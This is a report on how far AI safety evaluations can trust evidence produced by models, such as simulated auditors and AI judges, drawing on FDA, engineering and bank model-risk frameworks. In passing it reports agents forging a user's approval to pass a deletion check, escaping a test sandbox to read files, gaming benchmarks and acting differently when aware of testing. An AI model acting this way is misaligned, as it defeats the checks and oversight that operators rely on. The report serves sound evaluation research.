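# The Credibility of Model-Generated Evidence in AI Safety Evaluation

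## What counts as model-generated evidence

A safety evaluation is a test that helps someone decide whether to release an AI system, to whom, and under what restrictions. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, divides these tests into two kinds. Some assess only the system's output, for instance whether it can give accurate information about a dangerous virus. Others measure what happens when people use the system, for instance whether a novice plans an attack faster with it than without it. In both kinds, someone has to set up the conditions, observe the results and judge whether they are acceptable.

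AI systems now do much of the work of evaluating other AI systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, lists the manual steps as building test environments, running the system, reading the transcripts and aggregating the results, and has published software that automates much of this. A finding about an AI system counts as model-generated evidence when it rests on the output of another model rather than on a human observation or a real outcome.

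In this report, the target is the AI system whose safety is being evaluated. The instrument is everything used to produce evidence about the target: the scenarios and prompts, any models that play a role or grade, the grading rubric, the settings and the software. The instrument can introduce errors that have nothing to do with the target but still look like findings about it.

### The running case

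Suppose a developer has built an agent that operates a company's computers. Staff give it jobs in plain language, and it opens files, runs commands, sends messages and changes settings to get them done. The company, as the agent's operator, has forbidden some actions, such as deleting financial records without written approval. To decide whether to release the agent, the developer needs to know how often it takes a forbidden action.

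An agent can go wrong without anyone intending harm. *OSGuard* (2026), a set of tests for computer-operating agents, concentrates on harmless instructions that become dangerous when the agent takes a step that looks like progress but breaks a constraint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a real instance from the company's internal use. A deletion would free computing capacity that an experiment needed, but a check blocked this destructive operation until the user explicitly approved it. The agent satisfied the check by attributing to the user a statement the user had never written.

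"How often does the model take a forbidden action?" is a better question than "Is the model safe?". In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, Pathmanathan (2024) explained how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wants device makers to frame the question that a computer simulation will help answer. The question should be about the real world, not the simulation, and "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The question about forbidden actions meets both requirements, but the developer still has to define "forbidden action". Anthropic scores "ignoring explicit constraints" and "approval-gate bypass" as separate behaviours. Mythos 5.1 ignored constraints less than earlier models did but was slightly more likely than Claude Opus 5 to bypass an approval gate, so whether the newer model takes forbidden actions less often depends on which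 behaviour the developer counts.

### Direct testing and its three substitutes

Direct testing means observing the target in real or closely matched conditions, where either qualified people judge the results or anyone can check the outcome. The developer could let a few dozen office workers use the agent for a month on a faithful copy of the company's network while security engineers review the logs. It could also have a program compare the files before and after each job, much as *OSGuard* scores a run by the state of the computer. The comparison is automated, but it is not model-generated evidence, because anyone can check whether a file is missing without relying on a model's judgment.

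Many outcomes cannot be checked that way. In the case of the invented quotation, the check looked for an approval and found one. For such outcomes, developers use an AI judge, a model that reads the target's output and grades it against a rubric. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, includes a judge that decides whether an unsafe action occurred. The judge must answer "present", "absent" or "ambiguous" from the supplied evidence alone and cite the steps it relies on. A second judge separates justified refusals from excessive ones where fixed policy and authorisation checks cannot. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that work alongside people, uses both a check against a registry of authorisations and a judge's audit of the agent's actions. Under the audit, one unsafe action fails the whole run even if the agent later repairs the damage. That rule suits the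 running case, since an agent that deletes a ledger and then restores it has still done what its operator forbade.

Simulated red-teaming is a search for failures in which models supply the test conditions by playing the attackers, the users or the surroundings. For example, a model can write the requests that office workers would otherwise write, and the developer can choose how impatient, confused or dishonest the simulated workers are.

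A predicted risk score goes further and estimates how often or how badly the target will fail in conditions that nobody has tested. The demand for such estimates comes from rare failures. If the agent took a forbidden action once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 4,100 sessions would have about two chances in three of finding none, while customers running a million sessions a month would see about a hundred. Anthropic accepts that some behaviours are too rare to characterise well with any feasible number of test sessions, and regards this as an inherent limit of behavioural testing. A developer who still wants an estimate for these behaviours has to get it from a model, either a language model or a statistical curve fitted to more common failures.

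### One evaluation from start to finish

The open-source toolkit Petri combines these parts. Anthropic launched it in October 2025 and has used it in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs developed a later version, *Inspect Petri*, in collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute.

An evaluation begins with a scenario, often a single paragraph. For the running case, a person might write that the agent must free space on a full file server before a deadline, that the operator has forbidden it to delete financial records without written approval, and that the test is meant to show whether it deletes them anyway.

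The auditor, a model that plays the attacker, user or investigator, turns the paragraph into a live session. It invents the manager who wants the job done, writes the target's standing instructions and sends messages in the manager's name. It can also make up what the tools return, so that when the target lists a folder's contents, the auditor invents the file names. The auditor's output then replaces the real user and real computer that a human tester would otherwise observe. Some set-ups keep a real computer. In Anthropic's main runs for the 2026 system card, the auditor could connect the target to working tools on isolated machines, and only a smaller set of about 720 scenarios relied on the auditor to simulate every tool result.

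The target's behaviour in this invented situation is its own, and the software records the exchange in a transcript. By default, Petri allows up to 30 turns and lets the auditor rewind and try a different approach if, for example, the target refuses to delete the records.

A judge model reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on each behaviour in a list (the standard set has 38), with a written justification that cites particular messages. This is the other step where a model replaces a person, in this case a qualified reader. Software averages the scores across sessions. People at the developer look at the averages, and perhaps a sample of transcripts, and decide about the release.

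The developer wanted a frequency but received an average grade on a ten-point scale. The grades came from scenarios that somebody picked for being revealing, in sessions where the auditor could try again after a refusal. In Anthropic's audit, a single session can contain dozens of separate conversations from the target model's point of view. To get closer to a frequency, the developer would need a judge that gives a yes-or-no verdict on each session, scenarios that occur in the same proportions as in ordinary office work, and an auditor that cannot rewind. The same software could do all of this, but the resulting evaluation would probably be worse at finding unusual failures.

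### Why developers use it

The most obvious reason is volume. For the September 2026 system card, Anthropic ran about 4,100 sessions on each model it compared, using about 2,100 scenario descriptions, most of them handwritten. Its judge scored the transcripts on several dozen behaviours. At twenty minutes a session, one person working full time would need about 34 weeks to read the sessions for one model. Across the whole alignment assessment, experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts that the evaluations generated.

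Meridian Labs says a full default audit, with more than 170 scenarios, takes a few hours and costs a "non-trivial" amount in model access. A developer can afford to repeat that during training, and Anthropic did test successive snapshots of Mythos 5.1 before the final one. A month-long office trial of every snapshot would not be feasible.

Some conditions are also too dangerous to test in the real world. As CSET observes, nobody evaluates biological risk by carrying out a biological attack, and no company will let a developer use its live accounts to test whether an agent destroys them. Isolated test machines reduce the danger but don't remove it. An outside partner of Anthropic's found that in one of thousands of trials, Fable 5.1 had exploited a flaw in the test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity, and the partner has since fixed the flaw.

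The remaining reason is that people struggle to grade some outputs. A long session may contain hundreds of commands, and a tired reader can miss the one that breaks a rule. A model does not necessarily do better. During the training of Mythos 5.1, some practice environments rewarded the model for guessing passwords at a login screen, and Anthropic's staff noticed this through manual review. The company adds that its model-based classifiers often could not tell whether an action in these complicated environments should count as cheating. When people struggle to grade outputs, they have a reason to want a model's help, but they also lose the easiest way to check that help, which is to compare the model's grades with their own.

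### Direct testing is also a proxy

The office workers in the month-long trial know that it is a trial. The copied network has no payroll deadline to meet, and the next customer will forbid different things. CSET points out that many measures in safety evaluation are proxies for the risk that concerns people, and human testers add noise of their own. It cites a study of biological attack planning in which differences in participants' expertise were more likely than access to a language model to affect their success.

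Observing real use gives the most direct evidence of how a model behaves. Anthropic monitors its models' work inside the company, and found Fable 5.1 circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of monitored completions (single model outputs). The developer in the running case could not simply apply that figure to its own model's work, because one office job can take many completions, the users were staff of an AI company working under its rules, and the automated pipeline that produced the count may have missed cases.

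Simulated tests have these problems and others. Anthropic concedes that its scenarios do not follow the distribution of real deployments. The target may also recognise that it is being tested and act accordingly. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that such awareness appeared to shape a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for the newer Claude Mythos 5.2.

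In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat every score as support for an inference about something the test does not measure directly. They warn that grading by models can add uncertainty when nobody anchors it to human judgement or to the outcome of the task. On this view, both direct testing and model-generated evidence require the developer to make assumptions, but model-generated evidence requires more. After the office trial, the developer must assume that the trial resembles deployment. After an automated audit, it must assume the same of the audit, and also that the simulated manager pressed the agent as a real one would and that the judge's grades match an expert's. The developer can check each added assumption, at least in part.

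### Verification, validation and credibility

Engineers who rely on computer simulations call such checks verification and validation. Verification tests whether the instrument runs as designed, and validation tests whether its results match reality closely enough for the purpose. For example, confirming that a kitchen scale shows zero when empty, and grams when set to grams, is verification, while putting a certified 500-gram weight on it and reading the display is validation. A scale can pass the first check and fail the second if it works as designed but the design is poor.

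For the forbidden-action test, verification would include checking that the target received the operator's prohibition in every session and that the log captured every command. Validation would include comparing the judge's verdicts with those of security engineers on the same transcripts. If the target never received the prohibition, agreement between the engineers and the judge would be worth very little.

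Credibility is trust in an instrument, based on evidence of this kind. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence about drugs, ties that trust to a "context of use", the model's specific role and scope in answering a question. It calls for more proof where a wrong answer would do more harm. The agency had practical reasons to be specific, since it had dealt with more than 500 drug submissions with AI components since 2016, for purposes as different as predicting patient outcomes and analysing large datasets.

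An instrument is credible only for particular uses. A kitchen scale can be trusted to weigh flour but not a 50-milligram dose of medicine. Anthropic similarly explains that the absolute scores from its own audit partly reflect the mix of scenarios and are mainly useful for comparing models. The developer might reasonably use such an audit to learn whether its new agent ignores constraints less than the previous version did, but not whether customers will see a forbidden action once in a thousand sessions or once in a million.

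## How regulators decide how much proof a model needs

Regulators of drugs, medical devices and banks all receive evidence from computer models, and each has had to work out how much more proof to require when more is at stake. For example, a bank may use one model to forecast branch visits and another to forecast mortgage losses, but only an error in the mortgage forecast could ruin the bank.

The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on drugs comes closest to AI safety evaluation, because it concerns AI models whose output serves as evidence. The FDA's "AI model" corresponds to the instrument in a safety evaluation, and the drug corresponds to the target. The draft does not cover AI that helps discover drugs or only saves office work, such as drafting a submission.

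### The FDA's seven steps

The sponsor (the company responsible for the drug) defines the question of interest (step 1) and the context of use (step 2), then assesses the model risk (step 3). It writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility (step 4), carries out the plan (step 5), and documents the results and any departures from the plan (step 6). Finally, it determines whether the model is adequate for that context of use (step 7).

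The FDA illustrates the first three steps with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant spent 24 hours under observation in a clinic after dosing, although some turned out to be at low risk. The sponsor now wants to use an AI model to predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory values, and to send low-risk participants home. The question of interest is which participants can safely go without inpatient monitoring. The context of use is that the model's prediction alone determines who goes home.

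Drug B is an injectable drug that comes in multidose vials. The manufacturer wants an AI system to examine images of every vial and detect any that hold the wrong volume. The question of interest is whether the vials meet the volume specification. The manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a representative sample from each batch, so the AI system is not the only safeguard against a bad batch reaching a hospital.

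To assess model risk, the sponsor rates model influence and decision consequence separately. Decision consequence is how severe and how probable the harm from a wrong answer would be, regardless of the model's part in reaching that answer. It is high for both drugs, because a participant wrongly sent home could have the reaction where nobody can treat it, and a wrong volume in a vial could lead to medication errors. Model influence depends on what other evidence there is. It is high for Drug A, where there is none, and low for Drug B, where the sampling would show a fault in the batch. The FDA concludes that model risk is high for Drug A and medium for Drug B.

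Reduced to its corners, the FDA's matrix looks like this:

| | Low decision consequence | High decision consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Low model influence | Low | Medium (Drug B) |
| High model influence | Medium | High (Drug A) |

The FDA works through only the high-consequence column. The other column follows from the FDA's rule that model risk rises with either factor, and the "medium" rating in that column assumes that the two factors count equally.

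The rating in the matrix does not depend on how good the AI is. The FDA states that model risk does not mean risk intrinsic to the model, so an excellent predictor and a poor one would both be rated "high" for Drug A. The sponsor needs the rating before it collects any evidence, because the rating determines how much evidence it must collect.

The plan in step 4 covers that evidence. The FDA may ask for very little for a low-risk model, but for a high-risk one it may ask for the model's inputs, outputs and architecture, the source of the training data, and how people produced the labels. It also wants performance figures with confidence intervals, from test data that the developers kept separate from the data they used to build the model. If a person will work alongside the model, the sponsor should test the two together. The sponsor should also report how well the reference method performs,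 because checking a model requires reasonably reliable answers to compare it against.

Much of this applies to an AI judge with little change. If the developer in the running case rewrites its judge's rubric until the verdicts match those of its security engineers on 200 transcripts, the FDA would call those transcripts tuning data. The agreement is then only weak evidence that the judge works, and the developer needs to test the judge on new transcripts.

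The FDA stops its Drug A and Drug B examples at step 3 because, it says, the right activities depend on details of a development programme that a hypothetical example cannot capture. Readers learn that the acceptance criteria for Drug A's predictor should be stringent, but not whether the predictor may send home one in a hundred of the participants who go on to have the reaction, or only one in ten thousand. The agency expects to settle such questions in discussion with the sponsor, preferably before the sponsor carries out the plan.

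If the evidence falls short at step 7, the sponsor can add other kinds of evidence, which lowers the model's influence. It can also test the model more rigorously, give it more data, put controls in place to limit the harm, or choose a different modelling approach. If none of these works, it has to revise or abandon the context of use. Adding evidence is often the most attractive option because it can move a model from Drug A's position towards Drug B's without anyone having to improve the model.

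The FDA has been slow to finalise the guidance. Covington's law-firm alert, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), still described it as a draft in August 2026, nineteen months after the agency published it. In *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, Bilodeau (2026) reported that the agency had lost its commissioner, its chief AI officer and its acting chief information officer. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, told Bilodeau it was unclear who was leading the FDA's agency-wide work on AI. Even the final guidance would only make recommendations, and sponsors could use another approach that satisfied the law.

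### The engineering standard behind the steps

In a footnote to the draft, the FDA traces the first three steps of this scheme to V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices. A typical such model simulates how a stent, the small mesh tube that holds an artery open, flexes with each heartbeat.

V&V 40 divides credibility into thirteen factors, which cover the software, the numerical calculation, the physical experiments used for comparison, and the relevance of those experiments to the context of use. For each factor, engineers choose a level of effort. When they compare a stent simulation with real stents, for instance, they might test one stent, several, or enough for a statistical analysis. The higher the model risk, the higher the level they should choose, though they may set a lower level for one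 factor than for another if they can justify it.

In November 2023 the FDA built on the standard in its final guidance on simulation for medical devices, which is also the source of the advice on framing questions that Pathmanathan explained. The guidance sorts credibility evidence into eight categories. Three are comparisons of the model with laboratory bench tests, with measurements in living subjects, and with data on a whole population of patients. A fourth is calibration, which is agreement with the data that engineers used to set the model's parameters. Like agreement with tuning data, this is weaker evidence because the model was adjusted to fit. The other four are code verification, the plausibility of the equations and assumptions, "emergent" behaviour (the model reproduces a known effect that nobody built into it), and checks on the numerical accuracy and uncertainty of the simulations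 actually used. A sponsor need not supply all eight, but chooses the categories that suit the model and explains why they are enough, given the risk.

Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering work on US nuclear weapons, took a different approach in its 2007 Predictive Capability Maturity Model. Reviewers score six aspects of a simulation, such as code verification and validation, from 0 to 3. A 0 means the case rests on little more than individual judgement, and a 3 means formal assessment with independent peer review. Sandia's levels describe how much work people have done on a simulation, while the V&V 40 risk rating indicates how much they ought to do. An evaluator could sensibly use both. A release report with a 3 for checking the software and a 0 for checking the judge would show readers that the judge had been checked much less rigorously.

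### What bank supervisors add

Unlike the stent, a bank's forecast of loan losses has nothing comparable to the laws of mechanics to support it, and in that respect it is more like an AI judge. US bank supervisors issued their main guidance on such models, SR 11-7, in 2011. In April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation jointly replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it, though they can still act on unsafe practices.

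The supervisors begin with a model's inherent risk, which comes from its assumptions, complexity, input quality and data limitations. They then consider its "materiality", which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank can sometimes measure by the size of the portfolio involved. Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. A model that helps the bank meet regulatory requirements generally carries more risk than one that does not. The more material a model is, the more rigorous the oversight it needs.

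Unlike the FDA, the bank supervisors include inherent risk in their rating, and this difference matters for AI judges. If a developer replaced a simple program that checks for missing files with a language model that reads transcripts, and used the verdicts in the same way, the model risk would stay the same under the FDA's definition but rise under the Federal Reserve's. The bank version seems better suited to choosing between instruments. The advantage of the FDA's version is that a sponsor cannot lower its rating by praising its own model, and in practice the model's quality is still considered later, as part of the evidence.

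A bank then has to validate the model, a process the Federal Reserve divides into three components. To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and choice of data, or compare it with other models if the theory behind it is hard to evaluate. Outcomes analysis compares the model's output with what happened, for example through back-testing. Ongoing monitoring checks whether the model still performs as expected after customers, products or markets have changed. The supervisors also want "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence and standing to get a model changed.

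Validation normally comes before a model's first use. If an urgent business need makes that impossible, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people involved and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring its performance more closely. An AI developer under pressure to release a model could similarly start with a few customers and give the model no access to financial records.

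The Federal Reserve addresses two risks that the FDA's matrix would miss. A sound and accurate model can still carry high model risk if someone misapplies it, for example if a developer reports an automated audit's average score as a failure rate. The Federal Reserve also wants banks to consider risk in aggregate, because several models may depend on the same data or assumptions and go wrong together. This could happen in an automated audit, where the simulated manager and the judge may be the same language model with different instructions. If that model does not recognise a forged approval as a problem, the manager may never create a situation that tempts the agent to forge one, and the judge may overlook a forgery if the agent commits one anyway.

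### One judge, three uses

The developer in the running case can now rate its own evidence. Its question of interest is how often forbidden actions occur. A wrong answer could cause many customers to lose records permanently, so the decision consequence is high. Under the FDA's rule, it stays high however the developer uses the judge.

Suppose the agent completed 4,000 test sessions and took a forbidden action in 40 of them, or 1%, but nobody knows this yet. The judge reads every transcript and misses 10 of the 40.

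In one arrangement, the judge only chooses transcripts for people to read. The engineers study the sessions it flags to understand what goes wrong, but the release decision depends on the month-long office trial and a separate random sample of transcripts that the engineers grade themselves. The judge has little influence because its mistakes reduce what the developer learns but do not affect the estimate. The model risk is medium, as with Drug B.

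That rating depends entirely on the other evidence. If the engineers read the flagged transcripts and assume the rest are clean, the judge alone determines which sessions go unexamined, just as Drug A's predictor alone determines which participants go unmonitored. The engineers would find at most 30 bad sessions and see no sign of the other 10. Model influence would be high, and so would model risk, even though people had read every transcript the report relied on. Grading a random 400 of the sessions the judge passed would turn up, on average, one of the 10 it missed.

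In another arrangement, the judge supplements a sample that people have graded. The engineers grade 400 randomly chosen sessions and find, say, four with a forbidden action. Their estimate is 1%, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 2.5%. The developer uses the judge's verdicts on the other 3,600 sessions to narrow that range. A simple way to rate the judge's influence is to consider what would remain without it. Here the developer would still have an estimate, but a less precise one, so the influence is moderate and the model risk falls between Drug B's and Drug A's.

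The developer could make the judge the only release test and ship the agent if the judge flags fewer than, say, 1% of sessions. In the example, the judge would flag 30 of the 40 bad sessions. If it raised no false alarms, that would be 0.75% of all sessions, and the agent would pass even though its true rate is 1%. The judge's influence is high because the developer would have no other evidence for the decision, and the consequence of an error is also high, as with Drug A.

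| Use of the evidence | Model influence | Decision consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge chooses transcripts; people also grade a random sample | Low | High | Medium |
| Judge chooses transcripts; nobody reads the rest | High | High | High |
| Judge supports a sample graded by people | Moderate | High | Medium to high |
| Judge is the only release test | High | High | High |

These ratings hold for a failure that happens in one session out of a hundred. If the agent took some especially destructive action once in 10,000 sessions, a random sample of 400 would have about a 4% chance of including even one case. The engineers' grading would then provide almost no evidence about that action, and the developer would in effect be relying on the judge alone, even though its procedure had not changed. Drug B has a milder form of the same problem, since a sample from each batch should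 reveal a filling machine with the wrong setting but will usually miss a single half-empty vial. So it seems right to rate influence separately for each kind of failure that matters, though neither the FDA nor the bank supervisors say this explicitly.

A developer that relies on the judge alone can use the options in the FDA's step 7. Having engineers grade a random sample would reduce the judge's influence, at least for the more common failures. Testing the judge on more transcripts would strengthen the evidence for it. The developer could require a person to confirm every deletion in the released agent or, where the outcome is a missing file, replace the judge with a program that compares files. It could also stop estimating how often failures occur and use the judge only to compare versions of the agent.

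### What carries over to AI evaluation

Two of these schemes formally exclude AI judges. The FDA's 2023 device guidance covers only models built from known laws of physics, chemistry or physiology, not models that learn from data. The bank supervisors exclude generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because it is "novel and rapidly evolving". In the same footnote, the Federal Reserve keeps simpler machine learning within scope and tells banks to rely on their own risk management for the excluded types. The FDA's draft for drugs covers AI models generally, but many of the details it requests, such as the features and the loss function, suit a model that predicts a number from a table of patient data better than one that reads a transcript and writes a verdict.

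The FDA's draft suggests that the reasoning carries over to other kinds of models. When the FDA adapted V&V 40 for AI, it kept the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk, but not the standard's thirteen factors. The parts it kept concern the decision and the role of the evidence in it, so they apply whether the evidence comes from a simulated stent or a language model. Proportionate proof also applies to both, because it makes sense to demand more before relying on a model's evidence if a wrong answer would do more harm or if there is less other evidence.

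The detailed evidence is harder to transfer. A stent simulation solves equations for how metal bends under load, which engineers understood long before anyone designed the stent. They can check the software by running it on a problem with an exact solution, and by dividing the simulated metal into smaller and smaller pieces until the result stops changing. No equation connects a transcript to the correct verdict, so neither check applies to the judge.

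Here is how the eight categories from the device guidance might apply to the judge in the running case:

| Category of evidence | For a stent simulation | For an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Code verification | The software solves problems with exact answers | Applies to the surrounding software, but not to the verdicts |
| Calibration | The model fits the data used to set its parameters | The judge agrees with engineers on the transcripts used to write its rubric |
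| Bench tests | The results match laboratory measurements | The judge agrees with engineers on staged sessions |
| Living subjects | The results match measurements in animals or patients | The judge agrees with engineers on sessions from real use |
| Population data | The spread of results matches that in a group of patients | The judge's failure rate matches the rate that people found in a trial |
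| Emergent behaviour | The model reproduces a known effect that nobody built in | The judge catches a kind of violation that its rubric omits |
| Plausibility | The equations and assumptions are sound | Weak: a convincing explanation need not be what produced the verdict |
| Numerical accuracy and uncertainty | A finer calculation gives nearly the same answer | Repeated runs show how much the verdicts vary, but there is no grid to refine |

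The comparisons with reality carry over fairly well from physical simulations to AI judges. Evidence that depends on theory, which is important in physical simulations, carries over least well. If engineers have checked a stent model at a low and a high blood pressure, they have good reason to trust it at pressures in between, because the same equations hold throughout and the metal will behave next year as it does now. But a judge that is right about deleted ledgers and leaked passwords may still be wrong about forged approvals, and the next version of the agent may break rules in ways the engineers never saw when testing the judge.

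This contrast can be overstated, since living tissue varies from patient to patient and device models often contain parameters fitted to data. Banks have no laws of nature to rely on, so they compare their models' forecasts with outcomes and keep monitoring them. I expect a good AI evaluation to resemble bank practice more than stent engineering, with test cases close to the actual use and new checks whenever the judge or the agent changes. But while a bank eventually learns whether a borrower repaid, a company may never notice that an agent invented an approval, which leaves the developer with no outcome to compare with the judge's verdict.

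A developer may also know very little about the model it uses as a judge. The FDA asks sponsors that use a pre-trained model to specify the dataset it was pre-trained on. A developer that rents its judge from another AI company usually cannot do this. Bank supervisors have met the same problem with commercial software, whose vendors may withhold the code, data and method. The Federal Reserve still expects banks to learn what they can about the design and performance of such products, and to keep comparing their output with actual outcomes.

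### The FDA's 2026 questions about AI graders and simulated patients

In August 2026 the FDA addressed generative AI inside medical devices, such as a chatbot that advises patients, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The agency describes it as a paper for discussion only, which proposes no policy change and sets no expectations for evidence. Comments closed on 19 October, and the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reports in *GenAI* that it counted more than 500.

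The paper contains a grid that Covington calls conceptually similar to the matrix for drugs. One axis is again the harm from a wrong output, but the other is how independently the device acts, from offering general information to taking action with no supervision. Innolitics, a consultancy for makers of medical software, gives some of the FDA's examples in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026): advice to use hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, and advice on adjusting an insulin dose ranks high even though the device only supplies information. The grid therefore rates the system being evaluated, whereas model influence in the drug draft rates the evidence. An office agent that deletes files unsupervised would rank high on the device grid even if people had done all the testing.

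The proposed testing would begin with benchmarking, which puts the finished device through standard tests outside the clinic. Clinical confirmation would then check the device in real or representative conditions, though not necessarily through a new clinical trial. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, considers these essentially verification and validation under new names. She objects that the FDA does not first address how a manufacturer should specify what a generative device must do, since the acceptance criteria have to come from that specification. Covington notes that the FDA also does not indicate how much scrutiny it would expect in each part of the grid.

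According to the law firm WSGR, the FDA suggests in the paper that synthetic data, simulations and "virtual patient avatars" could support standardised, automated testing, and asks how sponsors should account for the differences between synthetic and real data. The simulated patients would not be the only evidence, because clinical confirmation would follow. This would limit their influence, much as the batch sample does for Drug B.

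It also briefly addresses AI graders. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that sponsors would set the scoring rubrics, expert adjudicators and acceptance criteria in advance. The adjudicators should be independent of both the sponsor and the developer of the underlying model, and Innolitics quotes the FDA as adding that this "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". The FDA is evidently considering language models as graders, but under this independence principle a developer could not use its own model to grade its own agent.

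Innolitics says that such a judge must also be validated against a subsample graded by people. This condition is sensible, although it is the firm's own rather than a quotation from the FDA, and the firm sells the building of these judges as a service. In a method the firm published in 2024, engineers and radiologists audited an AI grader, which had to reach an acceptance rate above 95%, and a second AI model also checked the grader.

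The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists repeated benchmarking, clinicians' review of samples from real use, and checks for declining performance as forms of monitoring. The agency asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this work. Hall Render reports that the agency recognises those agents would need evaluation too and has asked the public how to evaluate them.

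## Verification: does the evaluation run as designed?

Most verification is ordinary software testing. Engineers cannot check an AI judge's verdicts against an equation, as they can the results of a stent simulation, but the judge is only one part of the instrument. In the running case, one script copies the company's files onto a fresh machine, another passes the operator's prohibition to the agent, and a third turns the judge's written verdict into a number. Any of these scripts can fail without an error message.

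### Faults in published agent tests

Much of what evaluators know about these faults comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposed two conditions for testing agents. An agent should be able to complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, and the scorer should report success if and only if the agent completed the task. Of ten widely used benchmarks, seven broke the first condition and seven broke the second.

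One of the ten, τ-bench, tests agents on customer-service work. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes these if the bookings end up unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38%, while one built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 35%.

Other faults made agents look worse than they were. OSWorld, which tests agents that operate computers, relied on live websites. After those sites changed, 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome browser section no longer worked, and one agent's score there was 28 percentage points too low.

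In 2026, researchers began using AI agents to find such faults on a larger scale. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) covers 168 benchmarks and reports critical issues, such as ambiguous tasks and wrong answer keys, in more than a quarter of the tasks examined. Removing the faulty tasks raised average scores on two benchmarks of programming and command-line work by 9.9% and 9.6%. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a tool that looks for ways to score points without doing the work. The tool found such shortcuts in all ten benchmarks it audited. In nine, the shortcuts worked on at least 90% of the tasks, generally because of a flaw in the benchmark's overall design.

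These audits are themselves model-generated evidence. A person can confirm a reported fault fairly easily by opening the task and looking. The makers of one scientific benchmark confirmed 12 faults that the tool in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) found. Missed faults are harder to count. On another benchmark, where experts had already listed the problems, the same tool exactly matched 83.3% of them. Auditing 50 complex tasks cost less than $15, so developers have little reason to skip this step, but a clean audit doesn't prove that the tasks are sound.

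### Where the forbidden-action test can break

The most worrying faults in a safety evaluation make the target look safer than it is. In the forbidden-action test, almost anything that stops the agent from working will have this effect.

The task files can contain errors, such as forbidding the agent to delete a folder that the set-up script never creates. The tools and the sandbox (the isolated machine where the agent works) can also fail. Suppose the file server did not load in 1,000 of the developer's 4,000 sessions. The agent could not delete anything in those sessions, so all 40 forbidden actions came from the other 3,000. The rate in working sessions was 1.3%, but the developer would report 1%. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the software stop the evaluation when it detects an interruption to an outside service, and that it clear out old data before each task. KernelBench, a test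 of code for graphics chips, had left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

The prompts to both the agent and the judge can be wrong. A faulty template may omit the operator's prohibition, and the agent then breaks a rule it was never given. The software may also cut the end of a long transcript to fit the judge's input limit, and the judge then answers "absent" without having received the whole session.

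Next, a program parses the judge's written answer to extract the verdict. Suppose 200 of the 4,000 answers break off before the verdict, and the program counts anything it cannot read as "absent". If those 200 include 12 of the 30 bad sessions that the judge would have flagged, the reported rate falls from 0.75% to 0.45%. Excluding the 200 sessions raises the rate only to 0.47%, because the long sessions that cause broken answers also contain a large share of the violations. The developer has to run the judge again on those 200 sessions.

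The target's answers can go missing too. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve commercial models on chemical and biological misuse, and separated refusals the model wrote from requests the provider's filters silently dropped. The rate of silent drops was as high as 78.6%. An evaluator who counted every empty reply as a refusal would attribute the filter's blocking to the model, and could badly misjudge how the same model would behave in a product without the filter.

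Mistakes in aggregation can be very simple. For example, many evaluations automatically retry a session that crashes. If an agent causes the crash by deleting files that the test machine needs, and the total includes only the second attempt, it leaves out one of the worst failures in the evaluation.

Finally, a poor log undermines every other check. If the log records the agent's messages but not its commands, the judge has only the agent's account of what it did.

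### Scripted agents and planted failures

A scripted agent follows a fixed list of commands instead of using a language model, so the developer knows in advance what score it should get. Five of them would cover the basic outcomes when the job is to free space on a full file server:

| What the scripted agent does | Job completed? | Forbidden action? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| Deletes only temporary files | Yes | No |
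| Deletes financial records with written approval | Yes | No |
| Deletes financial records without approval | Yes | Yes |
| Deletes the records without approval, then restores them | No | Yes |

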